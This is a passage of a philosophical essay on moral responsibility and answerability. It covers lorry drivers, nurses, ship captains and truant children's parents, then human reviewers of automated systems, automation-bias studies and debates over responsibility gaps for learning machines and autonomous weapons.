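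The lorry driver meets the condition because he caused the child's death and, like every driver, had an obligation to guard against accidents. So the child's parents may demand an answer from him. He must explain why he acted as he did, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in what happened. If everyone already knows he was not at fault, a few words may be enough, and sometimes he need only apologize.

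Kiener contrasts his view with the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The lorry driver does not approve of hitting pedestrians, and he has no reason to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he is not answerable for the death. Kiener also distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability. Proving that he took care does not help a defendant who is strictly liable, but it can clear the answerable driver of blame.

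Kiener's argument starts from an idea of Gardner's. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and does not take them, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologizing. Kiener asks what the next best thing is for the lorry driver. The driver must not tell the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, because that would be callous and the disrespect would harm them further. By answering them, he acknowledges that they have a claim on him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, but admits that it is not a conclusive proof.

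Gardner's idea is a little awkward to apply to the driver. If the driver's obligation was only to take care, he fulfilled it, and it is hard to see what he has left undone. Kiener replies that what happened still fell short of what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve. The argument is simpler for someone in charge of something. Ed was responsible for finishing the dormitory, and on 15 August it was plainly unfinished.

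Kiener's condition does not apply to the first nurse, because nothing she did or failed to do caused her patient's death. She still owes the family an account of the night, but this does not refute Kiener, who claims only that the condition is sufficient.

### Is it fair to ask?

No one could have expected the driver and the nurse to do better with what they knew. Neil Levy thinks that responsibility requires awareness. In a passage from *Hard Luck* (2011) that Gardner quotes, he argues that we can reasonably demand an action from someone only if she could reach it by reasoning from her own beliefs and desires. Nothing the lorry driver believed could have led him to brake before the child appeared. If Levy is right, it seems unreasonable to give people responsibilities that they can fail to meet without being negligent.

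Gardner agrees that negligence raises a question about what people can reasonably demand of one another, but he finds Levy's conclusion far-fetched. A person may be responsible for seeing to it that a parcel arrives today, no matter how good her reasons were for thinking it would. If it is late, she may offer her careful planning as an excuse. She would have nothing to excuse if her only responsibility had been to plan carefully.

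Much depends on what follows from such a failure. Gardner thinks Levy may have punishment and resentment in mind, and he agrees that people should listen to excuses before they punish or condemn anyone. But he would rather begin with apology, repair and agent-regret. Hardly anyone thinks it unfair when a blameless driver chooses to apologize or insists on paying for the damage. Forcing him to do so may be unfair, but then the problem may be others' heavy-handed enforcement of his responsibility rather than the responsibility itself.

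Having to explain is usually the lightest of these burdens. In Gardner's example, a gas fitter leaves a boiler badly ventilated because the venting kit or his measuring equipment has a fault he could not have known about at the time. The householder asks him what went wrong. Levy would say that the fitter acted as well as he could given what he believed, and the fitter will say the same. Being asked to explain is not a punishment, because it gives him the chance to show that he was not to blame.

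This is a good reply when people are only asked to explain themselves, provided that others listen to the answer, but Levy's objection becomes harder to answer as the burden gets heavier. A nurse whose hospital suspends her without pay for a year while it prepares its questions bears much more than the burden of explaining. The reply also helps less when someone has to pay for the harm, because if he could not have avoided the harm, he could not have avoided the bill either, and explaining himself will not remove it. Gardner allows that strict responsibilities may be somewhat unfair, and that if they are, there must be a strong enough reason to assign them. Ed's chance of profit is such a reason, but the nurse had no similar chance.

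### One responsibility or two?

More radically, Gardner also challenges the distinction between responsibility before and after an event. He used to think that "responsible" had a prospective and a retrospective sense, but he now thinks there is a single responsibility, which people can describe at different times.

Gardner relies on what he calls the *continuity thesis*. A person who fails in a duty at once acquires a fallback duty to do the next best thing she still can. A clerk who forgot to turn off the office lights, for example, has a new duty to go back and turn them off. Gardner thinks this duty belongs to the same responsibility as the original one because the reasons for both are the same. So if someone tells the clerk "You were responsible for turning off the lights" and then adds "You are responsible for their having been left on", Gardner thinks the speaker has made essentially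 the same point twice.

An apparent counterexample is a new Home Secretary, the British minister in charge of policing and immigration, who finds that her predecessor failed to deliver a report due last month. The predecessor was responsible for delivering it, but the new minister has to face the complaints and put things right. Gardner once thought this showed that the two responsibilities were distinct. He now says that the new minister inherits the original responsibility retroactively when she takes the job, so she counts as having been responsible for delivering the report on time, although she could not have done it. He accepts that this might be unfair to her and would then need a strong justification, but he does not find it incoherent.

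It is not clear what the backdating adds. The new minister can finish the report, explain the delay and perhaps apologize for the department, as she has to, without anyone pretending that she was in charge last month. Gardner himself describes insurers this way. When a driver causes damage, his insurance company acquires a new responsibility to pay, but nobody supposes that it was ever responsible for his driving. The new minister also cannot give the same kind of answer as her predecessor, because he can give his own reasons for neglecting the report and she can only pass them on, rather like Kiener's eyewitness.

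The continuity thesis works well for the lights, because turning them off late still saves some electricity. It is less convincing when the good has been lost altogether. The nurse checked on her patient to keep him safe, which she can no longer do after his death. She talks to his family mainly for their sake. Gardner could reply that the reasons for looking after a patient always included his importance to his family. But if he widens the set of reasons every time a new duty appears, the claim that the reasons have stayed the same becomes less informative.

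Duff holds that prospective responsibilities help to determine retrospective ones, so a parent answers for her child's truancy only because it was her responsibility to see that he went to school. The prospective responsibility can be the reason for the retrospective one without being identical to it.

But even if Gardner is right, being in charge of something does not mean being to blame for it. He treats being in charge and having to answer as the same thing, and leaves blame as a further question. In his view, questions about fault mostly come up when someone offers a justification or an excuse, after people have settled that the matter was her responsibility. The new minister is responsible for the late report, in his sense, but she has a complete answer to anyone who blames her for it. Likewise, the two nurses had the same charge, but only the one who slept was to blame.

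### Command at sea

Adams opens his paper with examples of responsibility for outcomes. One is a ship's captain, who has to get the ship and everyone aboard safely to their destination, not merely try to. United States Navy Regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for her command "absolute", and she keeps it even when she delegates the details. Suppose her ship strikes an uncharted rock while she is asleep and a well-rested, qualified officer has the watch. She will have to explain what happened, although neither she nor the officer did anything wrong.

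The Royal Navy used to court-martial captains who lost their ships, even when no one suspected them of a fault. In October 1790 a court martial tried William Bligh for the loss of the *Bounty*, which mutineers had seized the year before, and honourably acquitted him. Bligh had to answer for the loss, but the Admiralty soon promoted him and gave him another ship. Because the trial was routine, other officers had no reason to treat the summons as a sign of guilt.

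Removing a captain from command is harder to justify. The United States Navy often says it does this because it has lost confidence in the officer's ability to command. Removal for this reason is meant to protect the ship and its crew, not to punish the captain. An admiral may reasonably remove the captain during an inquiry, before anyone knows whether she was at fault. But if the inquiry clears her, this reason no longer applies, because hitting an uncharted rock does not show that she commands badly.

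The navy might still refuse to give her another ship. It could say that a few lucky voyages would have helped her career, so she must accept bad luck too, or that a strict rule keeps other captains alert. These arguments may justify the decision, but they have nothing to do with her ability, and the navy should not pretend they do. It should also say publicly that she was not at fault. If it lets people believe she was, she will suffer much of the disgrace of a punishment she did nothing to deserve.

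### Parents and truancy

Section 444(1) of the Education Act 1996 lets English courts convict the parents of truants, and Duff points out how strict it is. There are a few defences, such as the child's illness, but a mother cannot plead that going to school was her son's own responsibility, or that she told him to go and punished him when he didn't. Suppose she walks him to the gate every morning and he climbs over the back fence. The school can fairly ask her to explain his absence, come to meetings and help find out why he runs away, because these are ways of continuing to meet her responsibility for getting him to school.

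A conviction is different, because a court that convicts someone condemns her as a wrongdoer. Levy's objection is strongest here, and Gardner should be sympathetic to it, since he thinks people ought to hear excuses before they condemn anyone. The fact that parents often pay for windows their children break does not answer the objection. Adams defends that kind of payment but deliberately leaves punishment aside, and parents cannot insure against a criminal record as they can against having to pay for damage.

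Supporters of the offence can argue that the fines are usually modest, that a court cannot easily find out what happens in a family's home before school, and that a strict rule makes parents try harder. These are reasons to put pressure on parents, but they don't show that a mother who did all she could has committed a wrong. A civil payment or an order to attend meetings would also put pressure on her. English law takes some account of fault. A parent who knows that her child is missing school and fails to make him go may be guilty of a separate, more serious offence, punishable by prison, but a parent who is not at fault can still be convicted of the lesser one.

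## What a reviewer or operator of an automated system has in charge

A mother whose son plays truant knows she was supposed to make sure he went to school. When a machine does most of the work, it is often less clear what a person is in charge of. A benefits agency may use a computer program to decide claims and pay a reviewer to accept, change or reject each decision. A company that tests self-driving cars may put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car is about to hit something. The safety driver is a human operator, a person who supervises an automated system as it runs.

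Reviewing and operating an automated system are both forms of "human oversight". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines this as at least one person supervising a system, typically with the authority to influence what it does or what effects it has. The definition does not specify what the person has to look after.

### Outcome, check and system

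A reviewer could have charge of three different things. She has *charge of the outcome* if she owes it to the claimants to make sure they get the right decisions. She has *charge of the check* if she has to make sure each decision is carefully examined. She has *charge of the system* if she has to keep the program fit for its work and has the power to change, limit or stop it.

Suppose a woman qualifies for housing benefit, but the program refuses it because her employer printed the wrong wage on her payslips. The reviewer reads the payslips, finds that the sums are right and approves the refusal. The reviewer has failed if she was in charge of the outcome, because the woman has not received her money, but not if she was in charge of the check, because nothing in the file could have shown her the mistake. She would have failed in the check if she had approved the refusal without opening the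 payslips, even if the refusal had been correct.

Now suppose she has noticed for weeks that the program treats a single bonus as a monthly wage. If she has the power to take such claims out of the program but doesn't, she fails in her responsibility for the system. This is true even if she corrects every such mistake in the claims she reviews, because her colleagues may be missing some in theirs.

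A radiologist may read brain scans with software that marks possible aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). If she is in charge of the outcome, she fails when she clears a patient who has an aneurysm, and also when she sends a healthy patient for a risky examination. If she is in charge of the check, she fails when she looks only at the places the software has marked. She is seldom in charge of the software itself. If an update doubles the false alarms, she can complain, but the hospital's managers decide whether to switch the software off.

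A safety driver who is reading messages when a pedestrian steps into the road has failed to carry out her check, even if the car brakes by itself. If she is watching and brakes at once, but the car is too close to stop, the driver did nothing wrong even though the pedestrian is hurt. She is also in charge of the system to a limited extent, because she can stop the car. She fails in that responsibility if she sees the car drifting towards the kerb and waits to see what happens. But she is in charge of only one car for one shift. Only the company can keep the whole fleet off the road at night or change the software.

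On Goodin's account, a person sees to it that something happens only if she can change course when it looks doubtful. A reviewer can correct the decisions in front of her, but she cannot reduce the number of mistakes the program makes or hire a second reviewer. So even if her employer tells her she is responsible for the whole outcome, she at most shares charge of it with the agency, which can do both.

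*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's senses of responsibility to automated systems. On its account, punishing a person for her role is scapegoating if she does not meet the other conditions for moral accountability or legal liability.

Some newer systems carry out long series of actions, which makes it harder to put anyone in charge of checking them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose software sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every item, the software would save her little work. They propose that she set its aims and limits beforehand, specify which items must come to her, and later read the record and revise the limits. By reading many items together, she might notice that the software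 has been turning away the same student for weeks, which she would probably miss if she read the refusals one at a time.

Under this proposal, she is mostly in charge of the system rather than the check, which also changes what counts as her fault. Baum and colleagues hold that she can be blamed if she set careless limits or never read the record. If she did both jobs well and the software still broke the limits, the provider has to answer for the failure.

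### Four hundred decisions a day

The figures in this example are invented. A reviewer at the benefits agency gets 400 of the program's decisions in an eight-hour day, so she has 72 seconds for each if she works without breaks. Two per cent of the decisions, or eight a day, are wrong, and she catches 70 per cent of those. On average, she corrects 5.6 errors a day and lets 2.4 through.

If the errors are independent of one another, she will miss none on about one day in eleven. So if she is in charge of the outcome, she fails on nearly every working day, and in a year of 220 working days she lets through about 528 wrong decisions. Yet she may never fail if she is in charge of the check. If careful colleagues with the same files and the same 72 seconds also catch about 70 per cent of the errors, she is meeting the standard of care for her position. The agency could test this by adding files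 with known errors to the pile and giving the same pile to several reviewers.

She also has to leave correct decisions alone, and there are 392 of them a day. If she wrongly changed one in a hundred, she would add almost four errors to the 2.4 she missed. An agency that rewarded her only for catching errors would give her a reason to reject too many decisions.

Suppose the agency now doubles her load to 800 decisions a day. She has 36 seconds for each and catches only 40 per cent of the 16 that are wrong, so she lets through 9.6 errors a day, four times as many as before. If she still caught 70 per cent, she would let through 4.8, so half of the errors she now misses are due to haste.

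The reviewer is not at fault for the extra errors if she works as carefully as anyone could in 36 seconds. The manager who doubled her load could have kept it down and could have foreseen what would happen. He cannot defend himself by pointing to her signature on every decision, because he knew how little time she had. But he may have a justification. If a flood had left thousands of families without money, quick payments with some mistakes might help them more than correct payments a month later. In that case nobody need be at fault for the extra errors, although the agency should correct them when the emergency is over. Saving the cost of a second reviewer is a much weaker reason.

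The reviewer may still be at fault for how she responds to a load that is too heavy. If she approves the last 400 decisions unread and records them as reviewed, she is doing what the careless nurse did by filling in a chart with made-up figures. The false record also makes it harder for anyone else to see that she has too much to review. She could examine 400 decisions properly and send the rest back unchecked, or spend most of her time on refusals, since a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Either is reasonable if she tells her manager what she is doing.

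### A software company doubles its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI tools to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. A colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

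The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an automated tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

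The reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but had far more code to comment on, so these figures do not show that they became lazy. Towards the end of the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

The code did not obviously get worse either. Programmers often undo a change that causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues call this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that it misses many defects and does not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Much of the earlier reviewing may have made little difference, or the harm may not have appeared yet.

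Either way, the company was measuring its progress by counting completed changes, which did not show that people were checking less. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes need no human review. That decision would make it clearer what each reviewer is in charge of. A reviewer who does not read an exempt change has not neglected anything, and if the change causes harm, the company has to explain why it was exempt.

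### How well people check machines

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss an error because the machine's answer influences her own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. He concluded from the research available at the time that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also thought that the policies made faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto junior staff. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

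*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is very high.

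In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with real detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The three least experienced readers were certain that these places were healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it, and they asked for many more follow-up scans when they used it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

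But the software also helped the readers work faster and find more of the real aneurysms. As a group they found 88 per cent without it and 97 per cent with it, and the least experienced readers improved from 69 to 100 per cent. A hospital that removed the software to protect them from false alarms would probably miss more aneurysms. The study had only nine readers, and it tested how people respond to false alarms but not what they do when the software misses an aneurysm. Their response to such misses matters because many of the readers assumed that the software would miss very little.

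*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-ray images before and after they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students.

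Some people check well but do not act on what they find. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation of breast imaging, trainee radiologists often classified an image correctly when the AI's estimate was wrong. In 19.4 per cent of these cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A supervisor who looked only at their classifications would have thought the check was working.

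Outside medicine, the results are more mixed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. In the Commission's own account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

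In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, staff used an algorithm to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers estimated that the staff's decisions led to smaller differences between racial, ethnic and income groups than the algorithm would have produced alone. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in the courts, cites several studies in which people often overrode the AI's recommendations. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were good at picking out the relevant facts from information the algorithm did not have.

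Differences in participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and who earn more by working quickly. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Motivation cannot explain everything, since Dratsch and Kim both tested radiologists on the kind of images they read for a living.

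Green's general conclusion now looks too pessimistic, because some people do improve on the machine in some tasks. His demand for evidence is still reasonable. The 55 per cent in the hiring and lending experiment and the gains in child protection came from different people doing different work, so an agency cannot learn from either whether its own reviewers catch its program's mistakes.

The evidence also affects what people can fairly blame a reviewer for. If most careful radiologists are less accurate after seeing a wrong suggestion, one such mistake is weak evidence that a radiologist was careless. But Sterz and colleagues suggest a precaution, which is to let reviewers see the machine's output only after they have made up their own minds. If a hospital has adopted this rule and a radiologist looks at the software's marks first to save time, she has not done the check properly.

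### What makes the charge fair

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to affect the system or its results, know enough about the situation, have control over her own actions, and intend to do the job properly. They hold that the first three are enough to make her morally responsible for reducing the risk. This seems too strong, because a visiting engineer who sees a factory robot go wrong and happens to know where the stop button is also meets those three. She ought to press the button, but she is not in charge of the robot. The conditions are more useful for deciding whether it is fair to put someone in charge.

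An organisation that gives a person charge of the check, or of a system, should make sure she has:

1. the authority to refuse an output or stop the system;
2. the information she needs to judge it;
3. enough time and attention;
4. the competence to do the work;
5. a way to report that she cannot do it.

A reviewer without authority can notice mistakes but not correct them. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that do not work, but even a working button may be of little use if pressing it brings extra work or a penalty. Suppose the benefits reviewer can approve a decision with one click, but rejecting one requires a two-page form and lowers her score for speed. She will probably reject fewer decisions than she should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Two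 of Kim's radiologists had the authority to disagree with the software, but said they would feel compelled to follow up whatever it had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

People also seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one.

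The reviewer needs to see the claimant's file, because she cannot find a mistake by looking at the program's answer alone. She should also learn what happened to her decisions. If a tribunal overturns a refusal that she approved and nobody tells her, she will probably approve the next one like it.

A reviewer whose load has doubled no longer has enough time for each case. Baum and colleagues say that institutions must treat the overseer's need for time and attention as non-negotiable. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, but a reviewer who has no time to open a file cannot check it, however little the machine influences her. A safety driver may instead have too little to do. She can spend hours watching a car that drives well, and few people can stay alert through that. Sterz and colleagues say that a person's oversight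 of a fleet of self-driving vehicles will fail if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Shorter shifts or a second person in the car would help a safety driver more than telling her to concentrate.

Competence is partly the reviewer's own concern, but the organisation chooses whom to appoint. Baum and colleagues think whoever puts a system into use has a duty to assign a competent overseer. Kim's results suggest that a hospital should not leave a first-year trainee alone to sort out false alarms, though the trainee may benefit greatly from the software when a senior colleague reads the scan afterwards. Training can help, especially if it includes examples of the system's mistakes.

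The last condition is needed because the others can fail without any manager noticing. The benefits reviewer knows before anyone else that 36 seconds is too short. If she has nobody to tell, she can sign for work she has not done, fall behind and face the consequences, or resign. Her report has to reach someone who can reduce the load, and she must not lose her job for making it. If she reports the problem and the agency does nothing, the agency has knowingly accepted the extra errors. If she could have reported it safely but kept quiet, she bears some of the blame, like the caretaker who never wrote the letter that would have got him the money for repairs.

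*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and of interface design second. Its argument fits conditions such as time and authority well, since a reviewer can't give herself more of either.

When a condition is missing, the reviewer, like the caretaker, is in charge of less but still in charge of something, and the agency remains responsible for the rest. Her heavy workload would not excuse her if she spent the afternoon watching films.

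### "She took the job"

An employer may reply that the reviewer accepted the job's limits when she took it. She applied freely, the workload of 400 decisions a day was in the advertisement, and she takes the salary. Adults are entitled to take difficult jobs, and an employer could hardly plan if staff could disown their work whenever it went badly.

The reply is partly convincing. A reviewer who knew she would have 72 seconds for each decision cannot later complain that she did not have ten minutes. If she claimed to understand benefits law but did not, she is at fault for taking the post, just as a surgeon is at fault for agreeing to perform an operation she has never learned.

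But the agency accepted the same limits when it designed the post. If careful reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in 72 seconds, the agency has chosen a process that lets through 2.4 errors a day. It can't hold her to the limits and demand results that nobody could achieve within them. The reply does not justify the doubled load at all, unless she agreed to that too.

The reviewer's agreement to her workload also can't settle what the claimants are owed. A woman who loses her rent money because of a wrong refusal never agreed to a 36-second check. Baum and colleagues argue that the duties of such a role come from the position itself and the interests it protects, not from a contract. On this view, the reviewer can't justify ignoring an obvious mistake by saying that her contract didn't mention it, and the agency can't defend the refusal to the woman by saying that the reviewer had signed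 up for the workload.

Unlike Ed, who stood to profit from the dormitory, the reviewer earns the same wage whether she lets through two errors or none, and the agency keeps whatever it saves by giving her 800 decisions to review instead of 400. Even if she agrees to take charge of the outcome on those terms, the agency has asked her to promise something that only the agency could bring about.

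## Whether anyone can take responsibility for what a machine does

The benefits agency could at least find out how often its program made mistakes. Other systems keep changing as they learn, and even their builders cannot always predict what the systems will do. Some philosophers think that when such a system harms someone, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

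### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, began with ordinary machines. According to Zargar and Babaii's summary in *Responsibility Gap in AI*, he held that the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does harm even though the operator followed the manual, and that the operator is responsible if she ignored the manual. This seems fair because the manufacturer can know how the machine will behave when used as directed. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes with experience. Matthias examined several designs, including neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that vary possible solutions and keep the best), and concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.

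Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that chooses its own targets kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but her orders did not determine whom it attacked. And there is no point in punishing a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow thought it wrong to use weapons in war if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

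The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system causes harm, sometimes no human had enough of either.
3. The system is not itself a responsible agent.
4. So sometimes no one is responsible for the harm.

Some philosophers reject the third premise, either because they think a machine could have the autonomy that responsibility requires or because people already treat some machines as responsible. Zargar and Babaii reply that these views rely on too thin an idea of responsibility. A program that produces an apology has not accepted criticism or recognized what it owes anyone. The premise seems true of both blame and answerability, at least for now.

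The first premise is roughly right about blame, provided that "could have foreseen" covers people who should have noticed a danger and didn't. But it is wrong about answerability, because Williams's lorry driver owes the child's parents an answer even though he could not have foreseen or prevented the accident. It is also wrong about liability, since an insurer can owe money for storm damage.

The second premise is true if it means nobody controlled the particular act. But the officer could decide whether to use the weapon. If she knew it often failed to recognize a white flag and sent it to a place where soldiers were surrendering, she is to blame for their deaths, even though she did not choose which of them it would kill. A gap in blame remains only where everyone took proper care, and then nobody deserves blame, just as nobody did when the first nurse's patient died of a clot.

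Putting someone in charge beforehand can therefore close a gap in answerability. If someone was responsible for looking after the people a system harmed, they or their families know whom to ask. Being in charge doesn't make a person to blame when she did nothing wrong, but it gives her duties, and she may be to blame if she neglects them. Zargar and Babaii point out that societies have closed gaps like this before. Natural forces have often hurt people when nobody was responsible, and societies responded by creating roles and giving the people in them the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. A town that keeps flooding can appoint an engineer, give him gauges and let him open the sluices. If he then sleeps through a storm warning and the town floods, the town can blame him, though nobody would have been at fault before he was appointed.

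### Accepting liability in advance

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens accepted that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap and proposed that a senior officer or politician fill it by agreeing beforehand to take the blame, and any punishment, for whatever the weapons did, even if the agreement was her only connection to it. They called this "blank check" responsibility and wanted to make it a condition of the post. They compared it to medical consent, in which a patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risks and cannot complain if one occurs, as long as the surgeon was competent.

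Kiener objects that nobody can make herself blameworthy by agreeing to be blamed. The officer deserves blame only if she was at fault, whether or not she signed anything. He makes the same objection to agreeing to be punished, because a criminal conviction condemns the person convicted. The comparison with consent does not answer the objection, because a patient who accepts the risk of paralysis has not agreed that he will deserve blame if he is paralysed.

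The law convicts people of some offences without proof of fault, so Champagne and Tonkens might say that it could convict the officer too. Kiener replies that most of these offences are minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden usually falls on people who profit from the dangerous activity. An officer convicted of killing prisoners would be disgraced, and she does not profit from the weapon as a factory owner profits from his machines. Her consent might make the arrangement fairer if she could decide each time whether to accept liability, but the responsibility gap would remain whenever she refused.

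These objections are convincing about blame and punishment, but they do not rule out every kind of liability. A minister could promise to resign if a weapon kills prisoners, and a manufacturer could promise to compensate their families. They could be held to these promises even if they did nothing wrong. The burden may still be unfair, as it may have been for the navy captain whose ship hit an uncharted rock.

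### Taking on the duty to answer

Kiener has argued that people can make themselves answerable at will, although they cannot make themselves blameworthy. Suppose a surgical robot paralyses a patient, and nothing about the case makes anyone answerable. The surgeon who used the robot can declare, either before the operation or after the harm, that she will answer for the harm. She then owes the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some attention to his recovery.

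Kiener compares this power to promising. A promise gives its recipient some control, because he can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. Someone injured by a machine has a similar interest. He wants somebody to owe him an answer, and he wants to decide whether to let her off. If he only gets a cheque from an insurer, he may feel that everyone has treated his injury as damage to property.

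Only people who helped to develop or use the system have this power. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the robot might insult the patient or distract him from the people he should be asking. Those who have the power are usually free not to use it, but Kiener thinks they may have to if the harm is severe and nobody else can give a meaningful answer. A hospital could also make using it a condition of the surgeon's job. This would be much milder than the condition Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because she would be agreeing only to explain herself.

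One objection is that the declaration is unnecessary, because a paralysed patient needs an explanation so badly that anyone who can give him one probably should. Kiener replies that the patient's need does not by itself give him a claim on a particular person, and that nobody can properly apologize for something she is not responsible for. This reply works for an engineer who wrote a small part of the robot's software and never met the patient, but less well for the surgeon. She was in charge of his safety during the operation, so she owed him an explanation before she declared anything. Her declaration may still reassure him that she will not try to avoid him.

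### Too many people to ask

Kiener has since argued that harm caused by AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. Many of the people who build, test, regulate and use a self-driving car are strictly answerable when it crashes, because they contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against one.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road ahead is clear. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither Carol nor Dan was careless. Kiener thinks that both must answer for the whole crash, because answerability, like blame, is not a fixed amount to be divided. Someone who contributed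 less may have a less stringent duty to answer, but they still have one.

In another example, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings had not. Kiener says that only Dan has to answer for the crash, because Carol's fault did not cause it. The example is less clear than he suggests, because Carol designed the backup to step in when other systems failed, and it apparently did not stop the car. If omissions can be causes, as McGrath holds, the backup's failure to step in may be one cause of the crash, and Carol should answer for it too. Kiener sets omissions aside, but backups and reviewers mostly contribute to harm by failing to stop it.

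He admits that abundance creates its own problem, because making everyone answer is impractical but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Putting someone in charge beforehand partly solves this, because it gives people a reason to start with that person. If a company had put a safety manager in charge of the car, asking her first would not be arbitrary, since she had agreed to look after the passengers before anyone was hurt. Carol would still have to answer when the inquiry reached the software.

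A critic may say that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if responsibility is missing and people need it. Nobody complains, for example, that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets. He doubts that people who can reliably get answers also need someone to blame, although he accepts blame when the answers reveal a fault. He may underestimate how much injured people want to see someone punished, though their wanting it does not make anyone guilty.

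### Setting limits before the machine acts

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply these ideas to the research leader whose software answers her mail and declines meetings. They call the aims and limits she sets for it beforehand a *normative agenda*.

Baum and colleagues argue that by writing and maintaining this agenda, the research leader is already carrying out a prospective responsibility. People's roles oblige them to guard against certain harms, and her agenda also comes from her roles. As a supervisor she has to make time for students, and as a member of a university she has to protect unpublished work. They add that, for someone who uses this kind of software, guarding against harm consists entirely of writing, checking and revising the agenda. So if the software sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, others should ask whether her agenda and her checks protected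 confidential work as well as her role required, not whether she foresaw that particular message.

The word "all" is too strong. She should also tell her students that software is reading their messages, and give them another way to reach her in an emergency. Baum and colleagues already count deciding whether to use the software as part of the same responsibility, so perhaps they could include these steps too. But the responsibility would then cover more than writing and revising instructions for a machine.

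They make three demands on the design of such a system:

- *Articulability*: she must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions. The software should usually decline requests from journalists, but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator.
- *Inspectability*: she must be able to compare what the software did with the agenda, and to see patterns across many actions. A million separate explanations would be useless, because she could never read them.
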